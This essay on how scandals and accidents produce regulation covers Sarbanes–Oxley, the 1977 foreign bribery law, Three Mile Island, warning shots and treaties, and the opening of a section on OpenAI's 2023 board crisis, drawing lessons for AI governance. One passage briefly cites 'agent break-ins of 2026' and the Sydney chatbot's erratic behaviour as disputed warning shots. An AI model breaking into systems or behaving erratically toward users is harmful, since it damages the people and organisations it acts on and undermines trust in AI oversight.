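Without WorldCom, Congress might still have passed a law in the autumn, probably one closer to Oxley's bill, or the two chambers might have failed to agree and dropped the subject. Passage seems at least as likely as failure, given how many votes both bills already had. WorldCom therefore largely determined when the law passed and how strict it was, but saying that it produced the law would be too strong.

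### Did the bill move with the victims or with the market?

The timing of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act suggests that the suffering of Enron's employees did not drive its passage. Prestwood and other ruined employees testified in the winter of 2001–02, when their losses were most recent. Four months later the House passed the version that accountants liked, and the Senate's version then sat in committee while interest faded. Congress rushed to pass the law in July without hearing any new testimony from employees.

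The fall in the stock market is another possible reason the bill passed. Share prices fell sharply from April 2002, and by late July the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost more than a third of its value in a year. Senators mentioned the decline openly. On 10 July Harry Reid of Nevada told the Senate that the market had dropped almost 300 points that day and that the bill would help to restore confidence.

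WorldCom's disclosure was the main reason Daschle moved the bill up, though months of falling share prices may have made that step easier. Prices were roughly flat when he acted. The index stood at about 975 on the day of the disclosure and again on 8 July, when the Senate began its debate. It slid to about 918 by the Senate's vote and then dropped sharply to about 798 on 23 July.

This last and steepest fall came too late to influence the Senate's vote, but it helps explain what the House did next. Republicans had let the Senate bill through quickly because they expected to soften it in the conference committee, where members of both chambers agree on a common text. By the time the committee met, WorldCom had gone bankrupt, the market was near its lowest point and the midterm elections were just over three months away. The Republicans accepted the Senate bill with only a few minor changes,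 in what Richard Gephardt, the Democratic leader in the House, called "an unconditional surrender".

News coverage also made delay politically risky. Between January and July 2002, the main television networks' evening programmes carried 613 business stories, 471 of them about corporate scandals, compared with only 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001. More than four fifths of the scandal stories called for government action.

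The accounting industry's lobbying against the bill "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit", according to a trade newspaper that Romano cites. Other businesses were divided, so Republican senators who sided with business had no clear position to follow. The Business Roundtable, which represents very large companies, supported the Senate bill, perhaps to distance its members from the firms in the headlines. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it because most of its members are small firms, for which compliance would be more expensive.

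The timing doesn't rule out a role for the employees. WorldCom might have mattered much less if Americans had not spent the winter watching Enron's retirees on television, and DeLeo and colleagues found that experience of a problem usually has to build up over several events. But the employees' losses were not enough to get the stricter bill a vote while the employees' stories were new.

### Who spoke, and about whom

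The bills came out of the House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees. Romano sorted the 65 witness appearances at their hearings into groups. Current and former federal officials made up the largest group, with 18 appearances, nearly all by people connected with the SEC. Academics and policy analysts made eight, the accounting industry six, accounting regulators six, institutional investors five, unions three and consumer groups two. She has no category for former employees, retirees or individual shareholders.

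People who had lost their savings testified at other hearings. The Law Library of Congress lists more than forty hearings on Enron, held by ten committees between December 2001 and February 2003. Prestwood appeared before a panel of the Senate Commerce Committee, which did not write the bill. These hearings gave the victims a national audience, but the committees that wrote the law heard mostly from experts.

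The most important expert was Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC until early 2001. In 2000 he tried to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, arguing that an auditor hoping for a large consulting contract would hesitate to offend the client. Members of Congress from both parties sided with the accountants, and he had to settle for a much weaker rule. After Enron collapsed, it emerged that Andersen had earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Levitt and Lynn Turner, his former chief accountant, revived the proposal. Jim Bunning, a Republican senator who had urged Levitt to slow down in 2000, now said Congress should write the separation into law.

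This is unusually clear evidence of a scandal's effect, because the proposal, its advocate and many of the legislators were the same before and after. It fits Wilson's account of the policy entrepreneur very closely. It also shows that Levitt hardly needed the employees, since the fact that helped him most, the size of Andersen's consulting fees, was about the culprit rather than the victims.

Fifty-three senators spoke about the bill on the Senate floor. Tougher criminal penalties came up in 23 of their speeches, more than any other subject. The new regulator and the limits on consulting each came up in 21. Legislators wanted to punish executives, which is consistent with the experiments in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer. They also watched the press, and Gramm complained that "the media has decided that the tougher bill is the bill with more mandates".

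Romano counted the topics of speeches, not the people mentioned in them, so her figures cannot show how often senators invoked a ruined employee, though many surely did. But when she explains why Republicans gave way, she has in mind constituents whose pensions and share portfolios had shrunk. About half of American households owned shares in 2001, directly or through a fund. These shareholders had no organisation, but they received statements every few months showing their losses, and they could vote in November.

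These investors only partly fit either side of the argument about AI. Their losses were diffuse, spread across tens of millions of people who would have been hard to organise. But the losses were also large, and a household that had lost a third of its savings knew it without being told by an advocate. Much of the loss was unrelated to fraud. Romano attributes the market's fall to the general condition of the economy and notes that by October, after the law had passed, the index was back at its July low. A good part of the pressure for the Act therefore came from people whom neither Enron nor WorldCom had defrauded.

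### What the Act gave Enron's employees

The Act created a public board to inspect auditors, limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and required companies' audit committees to consist of independent directors. Chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts and could go to prison for certifying false ones. Companies could no longer lend to their top executives, and defrauded investors got more time to sue. Nearly all of these provisions protect shareholders, and they protect employees only to the extent that they own shares.

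One rule did come directly from what had happened to Enron's staff. In the autumn of 2001 Enron changed the company that ran its retirement plan, which led to a blackout period of about two weeks when employees could not sell any of the shares in their accounts. Enron's share price fell by roughly a third in that time. The Act now bars directors and senior executives from trading their own company's shares while a blackout stops most employees from trading theirs, and it requires 30 days' notice before a blackout begins. This prevents an obvious unfairness, but it does not let employees sell their shares any sooner. An Enron worker under 50 would still have had to keep the shares the company had contributed.

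The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also protects employees who report fraud. If a listed company fires them for it, they can complain to the Department of Labor and win back their jobs and lost pay. This protection might have helped someone expose Enron earlier, but it would have done nothing for the thousands who did not know anything was wrong.

The employees had most lacked the right to sell their company shares. In April 2002, two weeks before it passed Oxley's bill, the House voted 255 to 163 for a separate bill that would have given workers that right, but the Senate never voted on a counterpart and the measure died. Congress granted the right in the Pension Protection Act, which Bush signed in August 2006. Under that law, employees can sell company shares bought with their own contributions at any time, and shares contributed by the employer after three years of service. Congress passed the law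 mainly to repair traditional company pensions, which had run short of money, rather than because of Enron's employees.

The two bills of April 2002 are the best evidence in this case against the idea that concentrated victims get laws passed. The scandal, the Congress and the House majority were the same for both. The pension bill, meant for the people who had lost the most, took more than four years to become law, while the bill for investors in general took three months. Employers opposed the pension bill because they liked to contribute shares, which cost them less than cash. No second scandal about retirement plans weakened their opposition that summer. But these obstacles concern opponents and timing, and the pension bill still had the more sympathetic victims.

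### Crashes and new securities law

The Act was also one in a long series of securities laws that followed market crashes. *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (Banner, 1997) surveys three hundred years of English and American history and finds that most major new rules on trading in shares came right after a crash. Parliament considered new rules six times between the 1720s and the 1770s, and every time prices had recently fallen or were still falling. New York passed the first significant American law in 1792, after a crash that year, and the federal laws of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929. New technology had no such effect. The telegraph and the telephone transformed trading, but no burst of regulation followed either.

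Stuart Banner, a legal historian, attributes the pattern to changes in opposition to regulation. He argues that suspicion of speculators has always been widespread, but in good times too many people are making too much money to want trading restricted. When prices drop, that resistance disappears, some of the market's supporters become critics, and proposals that have been around for years begin to pass. On this account, a crash can lead to reform simply because it stops a large number of people from making money, even if none of its victims are as pitiable as the Enron pensioners.

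Banner calls this a general trend with exceptions, and his own dates include one, since Parliament considered no new rules after prices fell in 1758–62. Romano adds a more striking exception from October 1987, when the American stock market suffered what was then its largest one-day fall and no large increase in regulation followed. The lack of a corporate scandal at the time might explain this, although Romano points out that a 1921 law on trading in grain futures (contracts to buy or sell grain at a later date) passed after a severe recession without any scandal.

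The 1921 law deserves more attention because it is the case in this history that best supports the view that concentrated victims matter. Farm prices had collapsed after the First World War and many farmers had lost their land. They were a recognisable group with heavy losses and strong organisations, they had campaigned against speculation for years, and they had just helped to elect a new majority in Congress. They got a law, though not the outright ban on speculation they had asked for. But Romano blames their losses on a glut of grain rather than on speculators, and the farm crisis went on for years. Organised victims could get a statute passed without having identified the right cause of their losses.

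Wider evidence supports the link between scandals and rules. A European Corporate Governance Institute working paper compares corporate scandals and regulation in 26 countries over more than two centuries to test whether regulation reacts to crises. INET's *How Well Does Financial Reg Work*, which also draws on 200 years of scandals and rules, describes the usual sequence as a scandal, then public pressure, then new rules, with Enron and Sarbanes–Oxley as its example.

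*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes that financial laws are mainly products of crisis. It argues that a wide range of events prompts them, that a single policy entrepreneur typically gathers support for each one, and that the coalition behind it is temporary and may break up while the law is still under debate. The 1977 rules on company accounts, which followed revelations of bribery, fit this description better than they fit Banner's. So does the 2002 Act's ban on loans to executives, which entered the bill three days after Bush had criticised such loans in a speech and which the Senate adopted without debate or a recorded vote. But such contingency explains the contents of the Act much better than it explains why 97 senators voted for it in mid-July.

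### Why scattered investors win after a catastrophe

Olson called people with a shared interest and no organisation a latent group. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, applies the idea to investors and to the law Congress passed in 2010 after the global financial crisis. He argues that smaller and better-funded groups, such as banks, normally outcompete investors for influence over laws and regulators. A major crisis interrupts this, because it encourages political entrepreneurs to take on the cost of organising investors. Once the crisis fades, the better-organised side regains control.

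This theory accounts for the events of 2002 more completely than a theory about sympathy does. It explains why Levitt failed in 2000 and succeeded two years later, and why the law helped investors, the group he and Sarbanes were acting for. It requires a large crisis and somebody willing to use it, but the victims need not be identifiable or belong to one firm.

Coffee does not expect the gains to last. He describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", a cycle in which regulators apply a new law with growing reluctance, enforcement weakens and legislators eventually trim the statute. Sarbanes–Oxley has followed this course in part, more at its edges than at its centre. The 2010 law permanently exempted smaller listed companies from one of the Act's most expensive requirements, an auditor's report on their internal financial controls, and a 2012 law exempted newly listed companies for up to five years.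 But the board that inspects auditors survived a constitutional challenge in the Supreme Court in 2010.

His argument about systemic risk, the danger that some banks' failure brings down the whole financial system, applies more closely to AI than anything about Enron does. Defrauded investors have at least some champions, including pension funds, unions and shareholders' lawyers. On systemic risk, even these may side with the banks, because safer banks may lend less, which may reduce employment. Preventing such a collapse is therefore "a political orphan". A frontier-safety law has the same difficulty, since some organisations that might speak for the public have members whose jobs or savings depend on the AI industry's growth.

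### Ready-made rules passed in a hurry

If reform has to wait for a catastrophe, legislators will write it in a hurry, and Romano thinks the result in 2002 was bad. She examined four parts of the Act: independent audit committees, the limits on auditors' other services, the ban on loans to executives, and the certification of accounts. Reformers had proposed versions of several of these long before Enron, and she argues that they had little to do with why Enron failed. Only the limits on auditors' services received serious debate. Across seventeen hearings, only five witnesses referred to any data on whether such services made audits worse, and legislators did not follow up. By her reading, most research found that auditors' other services did no harm and that fully independent audit committees brought no significant benefit.

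Romano also argues that the costs fell hardest on small companies. In a survey of finance executives, companies with annual revenue above $5 billion expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on outside help and extra audit fees to meet the rules on internal controls. Companies with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200, which is about fifteen times as much relative to those revenue cutoffs. But only ten small companies replied to the survey, as she acknowledges, and some of the expense may have been a one-time cost of setting up new systems.

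Her case is strongest on the process, because the record contains little evidence that Congress weighed these four provisions carefully. It is less convincing as a judgment of the whole Act, because she leaves aside the new regulator for auditors. More House members spoke about the regulator than about any other subject in the debate on Oxley's bill. Both parties' bills provided for one, although the parties disagreed over its design.

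Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act was unevenly drafted and that Congress did not vet it in the usual way. But he attributes the ferocity of the academic attacks to the Act's rejection of a belief held by many scholars of corporate law, that companies and states would arrive at good rules if left to compete. He thinks that company governance appeared to have improved, though he admits that nobody yet had conclusive data on whether the benefits of some provisions exceeded their costs.

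John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, defended the Act in 2007 as a work in progress that would give investors a lower risk of fraud in return for higher costs, and he advised improving it rather than repealing it. *SOX after Ten Years*, his 2014 review of the research with the accounting scholar Suraj Srinivasan, found that the research had changed few minds because so few studies could separate the Act's effects from those of other events after 2002. The review reports a view among informed observers that the Act's benefits at least roughly matched its costs and may have exceeded them. Even that modest defence is hard to reconcile with the word "quack". INET finds no evidence that new regulation in general curbs later misconduct. It even finds that rules predict more fraud in future, partly because companies move their activities to areas the rules don't cover, and possibly also because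 countries with more rules catch more offenders.

Coffee answers the charge of haste differently, accepting that reform laws often contain flaws but arguing that deregulatory laws do too. He thinks a reform law's flaws usually disappear soon after the crisis, once industry regains its influence, and that the greater danger is losing the useful parts as well.

The disagreement matters in practice because Romano wants Congress to attach safeguards to any law it passes in an emergency. One example is a sunset clause, under which the law lapses unless Congress renews it after calmer debate. If Coffee is right about the cycle, investors would have stopped paying attention by the time of that debate, but the industry would not. The exemptions of 2010 and 2012 do not settle the matter, since Romano could see them as the correction of a mistake and Coffee as the start of erosion. Neither disputes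 that Congress acted because of a crisis, or that the proposals were mostly ready beforehand.

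## Foreign bribery and Three Mile Island: two crises with few visible victims

Enron and WorldCom hurt so many people that they can't show whether Congress would have acted without victims. Two crises of the 1970s with few visible victims come closer to testing this. Between 1974 and 1977, hundreds of American companies admitted secret payments, many of them to foreign officials, and Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted without killing anyone, and American nuclear plants then had to change how they trained staff, planned for emergencies and checked on one another.

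### From campaign gifts to foreign bribes

The bribery scandal grew out of Watergate, the affair that began with a 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's offices and drove President Nixon from office in August 1974. During the inquiries, a special prosecutor charged several companies with illegally giving corporate money to political campaigns. Stanley Sporkin, the SEC's head of enforcement, followed the hearings. *The SEC and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (Black, 2012) recounts that he wondered how a listed company records an illegal payment in its books and what its auditors know about it.

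His staff found falsified records and "slush funds" that companies kept off their books. According to the SEC's *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976), some of this money had also gone to foreign officials. Longreads' *The Second Half of Watergate Was Bigger, Worse, and Forgotten* (2018) quotes Ray Garrett, then SEC chairman, calling the corporate payments "the second half of Watergate, and by far the larger half".

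In March 1974 the SEC told companies to disclose illegal contributions, and over the next year it took nine of them to court. When it saw how many more cases there might be, it invited other companies to come forward. It expected each volunteer to have people uninvolved in the payments investigate the past five years, to report the findings, and to forbid such payments. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, calls this an amnesty, but that slightly overstates the offer, because the SEC said only that volunteers were less likely to be sued.

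By April 1976, 89 companies had made disclosures. *Senate Report 95-114* (1977) counted over 300 companies, and *House Report 95-640* (1977) counted more than 400, at least 117 of them in the Fortune 500. The House report put the payments at well over $300 million. A U.S. House subcommittee chairman had already given a similar figure that April for only about 200 companies, so nobody seems to have had a reliable total.

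The most notorious payer was Lockheed, an aircraft maker and the largest American defence contractor. The SEC Historical Society's *Illicit Payments and Slush Funds* reports that in August 1975 the company admitted paying foreign consultants over $200 million in five years. Estimates of how much reached foreign officials range from Lockheed's $24 million to Brewster's figure of more than $100 million. The recipients included Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and Kakuei Tanaka, a prime minister of Japan.

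Congress moved slowly on foreign bribery. William Proxmire, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, got a bill through the Senate unanimously in 1976, but it died in a House committee. The SEC Historical Society's *Landmark Corporate Governance Reforms* attributes this to opposition from accountants and how late it was in the session. Proxmire tried again in January 1977, and the Senate passed the new bill in May. The House approved the final text by 349 votes to 0 on 7 December, as Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 699* (1977) records, and President Jimmy Carter signed it that month.

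The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act became law more than three and a half years after the SEC first demanded disclosure, whereas Sarbanes–Oxley took eight months from Enron's bankruptcy. No senator opposed the foreign bribery bill, yet it waited another year, perhaps because no constituent was suffering from the delay. Concentrated victims may affect how quickly a law passes more than whether it passes.

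### The accounting duties

The Act is famous for its ban on bribing foreign officials, which carried fines of up to $1 million for a company and up to five years in prison for an individual. But Seitzinger (2004), in *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, lists two other main parts, which cover how a company runs itself. One requires accurate books and records. The other requires internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that staff spend the company's money only as management has authorised, and that the records are good enough to produce proper accounts.

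These duties apply to companies with securities registered in the United States, including those that never do business abroad. They make the Act a corporate governance law as well as a criminal one, and Sarbanes–Oxley later built on them by requiring managers to report on their companies' controls.

The SEC had asked for the accounting rules but not the bribery ban. Its chairman, Roderick Hills, told senators that enforcing a ban did not fit an agency whose job was disclosure to investors. Congress nevertheless gave the SEC the power to enforce the ban through civil cases, largely because the agency's staff already knew how to investigate such payments. Black reports that the next chairman, Harold Williams, still regarded the accounting rules as far more important than the ban.

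The SEC also obtained reforms without legislation. The New York Stock Exchange made independent audit committees a condition of listing at the SEC's request, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2002. The agency used the scandal to pursue a wider programme, much as Arthur Levitt later used Enron.

### Who stood in for the victims

The SEC found the culprits before it had decided who the victims were. Wallace Timmeny, a former deputy to Sporkin, recalls in *An Overview of the FCPA* (1982) that the staff had to work out what the payments meant for shareholders and "came up with a number of theories". SEC Actions' *The Origins of the FCPA* quotes a newspaper's version of Sporkin's reasoning from 1976: the money belonged to corporations, corporations belong to investors, and the SEC protects investors.

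The 400 companies made payments of $300 million, an average of $750,000 each, so the loss per shareholder in a large company was very small. Some shareholders probably gained, since the bribes were meant to win contracts. Shareholders' real complaint was that managers had deceived them.

Honest competitors had a better claim to be victims. At a hearing in April 1977, the subcommittee's chairman, Bob Eckhardt, said that bribes steered business to inefficient companies and that a substantial number had been aimed at beating other American firms (U.S. House of Representatives, *Unlawful Corporate Payments Act of 1977*, 1977). The losing bidders were few and had money at stake, so Olson's theory predicts that they would organise. Yet the main business lobbies did not take up their cause. *Statement on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* (Staats, 1977) records the US Chamber of Commerce's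 opposition to the Senate bill as written. A few executives wanted a ban, including a former chairman of Gulf Oil, who said it would have helped him refuse demands from the South Korean government.

Citizens of the countries concerned arguably suffered most, because their governments bought aircraft and granted favours in return for bribes, but they could not vote in American elections. Brewster notes that the damage corruption does to poor countries, now the standard argument for laws against foreign bribery, hardly came up in the debates. The witnesses at the April hearing were members of Congress, the Treasury secretary, SEC officials, lawyers and a researcher on military contracts, and none of them had come to describe a personal loss.

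The scandal did involve one death. Eli Black, the head of the fruit company United Brands, killed himself in February 1975, and the SEC then discovered that his company had paid an official in Honduras $1.25 million to reduce a tax on bananas. His suicide drew attention to the payments, but reformers were unlikely to build a campaign around him because he had led the company that made them.

In their speeches, the bill's leading supporters presented the United States as the injured party. Frank Church, whose Senate subcommittee investigated multinational companies, said the subject was "a major issue of foreign policy for the United States" rather than one of morality. He and Proxmire feared that the bribes confirmed what communists said about capitalism and embarrassed friendly governments. Lockheed was especially awkward because it had survived on $250 million in loans guaranteed by the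 American government, and foreigners could easily mistake it for an arm of the state.

The damage abroad was real, although some accounts exaggerate it. Brewster includes Tanaka among the leaders whom the revelations brought down, but Tanaka had resigned in December 1974, more than a year before the payments to him became public. He was arrested in 1976, and the affair shook Japan's governing party for years.

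Harm to a country's reputation is spread so widely that no citizen loses enough to write a letter about it. But senators on the relevant committees felt responsible for foreign policy and heard directly from the people who conducted it, so they did not need constituents to raise the problem.

A law without organised beneficiaries may still be easy to neglect once it has passed. Brewster counts only 40 enforcement cases between 1977 and 1996, compared with 428 in the following twenty years. She attributes the slow start to foreign competition. Companies in Germany and Britain could still bribe, and even deduct the bribes from their taxes, so American exporters would have lost business under strict enforcement. Prosecutors became bolder after the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded a treaty against foreign bribery in 1997. Her evidence fits that explanation well and leaves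 little need to blame the lack of victims, although nobody with a large personal loss was pressing for prosecutions before the treaty.

### How much was due to Watergate?

The obvious objection to this case is that, in the mood after Watergate, a bill against bribery might have passed on almost any pretext. A president had just resigned in disgrace, and in November 1974 voters elected a large group of new Democrats who had promised cleaner government. Within a few years Congress also passed laws on campaign money, open meetings and officials' ethics.

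The objection is strong, but it still allows for reform without concentrated victims. Watergate had no ruined pensioners either, and it changed the national mood enough to help several laws pass. It did not guarantee passage, since Proxmire's first bill died in the House only two years after Nixon resigned. The objection does show that reform without victims may usually require a very large scandal. If it takes the fall of a president, a boardroom scandal at an AI company is unlikely to lead to new laws.

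Proxmire could also say that nobody disputed that bribery was wrong, so the bill's opponents mostly had to argue about drafting and enforcement. That advantage would be hard to reproduce for AI, because few people think it is obviously wrong to release a powerful model after a few weeks of tests. Lying to the public about the test results would be more obviously wrong, much as keeping a slush fund was.

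### The accident at Three Mile Island

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, pumps feeding cooling water to one of Three Mile Island's two reactors stopped. A valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open, and coolant drained away. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor's core melted.

Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, estimates that the two million people living around the plant received an average of about one millirem, compared with roughly six from a chest X-ray. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission calculated that the radiation would probably cause no cancer deaths, or too few to detect among the 325,000 that would occur in that population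 anyway. AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled historical warning signs, lists the harm as too small to measure.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the main health effect of the Three Mile Island accident was mental stress. Two days after the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles of the plant to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident.

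Not everyone accepted the reassuring figures. About two thousand residents sued over illnesses, but a federal judge dismissed their claims in 1996 because they had too little evidence that they had received a harmful dose of radiation. A year later, the epidemiologist Steve Wing and his colleagues argued that some cancers had risen where the radioactive plume had passed. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh followed about 32,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant for nearly twenty years and found no consistent evidence of an effect. On balance, the research suggests that the accident caused little or no physical harm, though some neighbours have never believed this.

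The company that owned the plant was the clearest loser. The reactor had been in commercial operation for only three months, and the cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

### What changed after the accident

In its October 1979 report, the Kemeny Commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and found that the NRC, as it then stood, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, training operators better, requiring tested emergency plans before a plant could get a licence, and setting up an industry body to set and police its own standards. Its members could not agree on a halt to new construction, so it did not recommend one.

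Congress did fairly little. In November 1979 the House rejected a six-month moratorium on construction permits by nearly two to one. A 1980 act that authorised the NRC's budget also made emergency plans a condition of new operating licences and raised the maximum civil fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. Carter rejected a single administrator and instead gave the NRC's chairman more authority, through a reorganisation plan that Congress allowed to take effect.

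The NRC did much more. It stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. It required utilities to plan for evacuation within ten miles of each plant, to put an engineer on call for every shift and to improve their control rooms and training. It also stationed inspectors at every site. Existing law already gave it the power to do all this, so the reforms needed only the regulator's agreement. Sarbanes–Oxley needed a majority in both chambers of Congress because no agency had enough authority over auditors.

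The trend towards stricter rules began before the accident. AI Impacts points out that the NRC was created in 1975 and that utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates would have hurt the industry anyway. The NRC approved no new reactor for construction until 2012, but Three Mile Island was only partly responsible.

Utility executives had begun planning their own safety body before the commission reported, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO writes standards, sends teams to inspect plants, and shows chief executives how their plants compare with others. The industry's insurer later required membership for coverage. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another accident at any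 plant could have closed plants across the industry.

Peer pressure did not always work. For years INPO warned the owners of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, about poor performance. They did little until 1987, when the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The utilities policed one another more effectively when they were backed by a public agency that could close a plant.

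The people who lived near Three Mile Island came closest to being the accident's concentrated victims. They were a recognisable, organised community with good reason to be frightened, and their main demand was that the plant's undamaged reactor stay closed. In 1982 voters in three nearby counties opposed restarting it by about two to one. A residents' group argued in court that the NRC should have weighed the psychological harm of living with the risk, but in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously held that environmental law did not require this. The reactor restarted in 1985. As with Enron's employees, the people nearest to the event lost on their main demand, and the reforms were aimed at a wider public.

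### What the accident meant

Birkland's 1997 book compared nuclear accidents with oil spills, earthquakes and hurricanes. A large oil spill leaves dead birds and blackened beaches, so nobody can deny the harm. At Three Mile Island there was little to film except cooling towers, and organised supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already at odds. On his reading, the argument after the accident was therefore largely about what it had shown. The industry's supporters could say that the containment building had protected the public even though several things had gone wrong at once, while opponents could say that trained operators had spent hours making a meltdown worse.

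The lack of visible injury kept that dispute going, but it did not prevent reform. Both sides could accept that operators needed better training and that nearby towns needed evacuation plans, and the reforms addressed those needs. They could not agree on whether the country should build more reactors, and Congress did not act on that question.

AI incidents, including the agent break-ins of 2026, are open to the same dispute. A comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* cites the pseudonymous essayist Gwern on Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved erratically in 2023. He thought that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since people can disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor bug.

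Three Mile Island was preceded by a warning that almost nobody noticed. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made a similar mistake. They caught it in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos urging new instructions for operators, but the instructions did not reach Three Mile Island. The Ohio incident didn't injure or frighten anyone, and it changed very little. Any estimate of how often near misses lead to reform has to include cases like this, but few histories mention them unless something worse follows.

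### When warning shots led to treaties

A survey of past warning shots, written to assess whether such an event could lead to international agreements on AI, includes Three Mile Island alongside better-known disasters. It uses "warning shot" broadly, to cover both near misses and events that did great damage.

| Event | Harm | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
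| Ozone hole, discovered 1985 | Mostly predicted | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Deaths, mass evacuation and fallout across Europe | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | About 800 deaths | Stronger health-reporting rules, 2005 |
| Ebola, 2014 | More than 11,000 deaths | No new treaty |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Millions of deaths | Treaty in 2025, without enforcement powers or the United States |

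The survey concludes that agreement is more likely when an institution that can bring governments together already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and a workable solution is ready. Chernobyl met most of these conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency had both Soviet and Western members, and its experts could draft a treaty quickly. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and exposed faults that Americans could fix at home.

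The number of victims predicts the results poorly. Ebola killed thousands of people and led to no treaty, while the ozone hole led to the strongest agreement in the table when scientists could not name anyone it had harmed. Negotiators had prepared a framework before anyone found the hole, and DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals responsible, had come to expect a market for substitutes. The ozone agreement is the survey's best evidence that lawmakers can act on speculative harm, but it depended on DuPont, the main opponent, changing sides.

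Chernobyl also prompted less reform than people waiting for an AI equivalent tend to think. Two 1986 conventions obliged governments to warn one another of an accident and to help afterwards, but a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves followed only in 1994. Three Mile Island had a slower influence through INPO, which became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators formed after Chernobyl.

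These findings are at most suggestive. The survey covers a few famous cases and draws its conditions from the same events it uses to illustrate them. The 2011 Fukushima accident fits its account poorly. The same international atomic agency was in place and the accident was given the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. The survey is also about treaties, which are harder to obtain than domestic laws. Still, the doubts it raises about AI seem reasonable. Investigators may struggle to say whether a model, its developer or a malicious user caused an incident, AI has no agency comparable to the atomic one, and the leading countries are rivals.

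### Which of these features AI crises share

AI governance crises resemble the bribery scandal because the culprits are large, famous companies, some of the evidence comes from the companies' own disclosures, and officials can describe the danger as a threat to national security. Church and Proxmire did not need to point to ruined shareholders to make that argument. The main difference is that AI has no agency like the SEC of the 1970s, which could use existing law to demand disclosure from any listed company and had an enforcement chief who wanted to do so. An AI company that deceived its investors would still face the SEC today, but one that was merely careless with a model might not.

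Like Three Mile Island, AI governance crises are technical, frightening and open to opposite readings, and one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. That shared risk could give AI developers a reason to set up something like INPO. But most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and regard many details of their models as trade secrets. Also, no federal agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, so a developer that ignored its peers would have less to fear than the owners of Peach Bottom did.

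*Warning Shots* (2026) argues that AI policy does not have to wait for a catastrophe, because concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and job losses could also create the political will. The bribery law is a precedent for acting without a catastrophe, though its supporters had undisputed public disgust and hundreds of corporate confessions to draw on. Three Mile Island is a precedent mainly for cases where a regulator already has the power to act. Where there is no such regulator, Congress has to create one first, and the 1979 accident offers little evidence about whether Congress would.

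## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and its restructuring

OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023 gave Congress an occasion to consider a regulator for AI developers. The board fired the company's chief executive and lost control of the company within five days. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) for the benefit of humanity. Donations did not cover the cost, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and staff could hold stakes. According to a Harvard Law Review chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI's website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure and owed its duties to the mission, so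 it could fire the chief executive even if every investor objected.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Greg Brockman, the company's president and until that day its board chairman, resigned in solidarity. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, largely as computing credit, then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research division.

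*The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) reports that over 700 of the 770 employees, including board member Sutskever, signed a letter demanding Altman's return and the board's resignation. The directors gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman came back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed with two new members.

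### Who stood to lose

| Group | What it stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who fired Altman | Their seats | Three of the four left the board |
| Staff | Jobs, and a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion | They kept the jobs, and the sale went ahead |
| Microsoft | An investment of some $13 billion | It kept its stake |
| The public | A board whose duty was to the mission | New directors, and no loss that anyone could measure |

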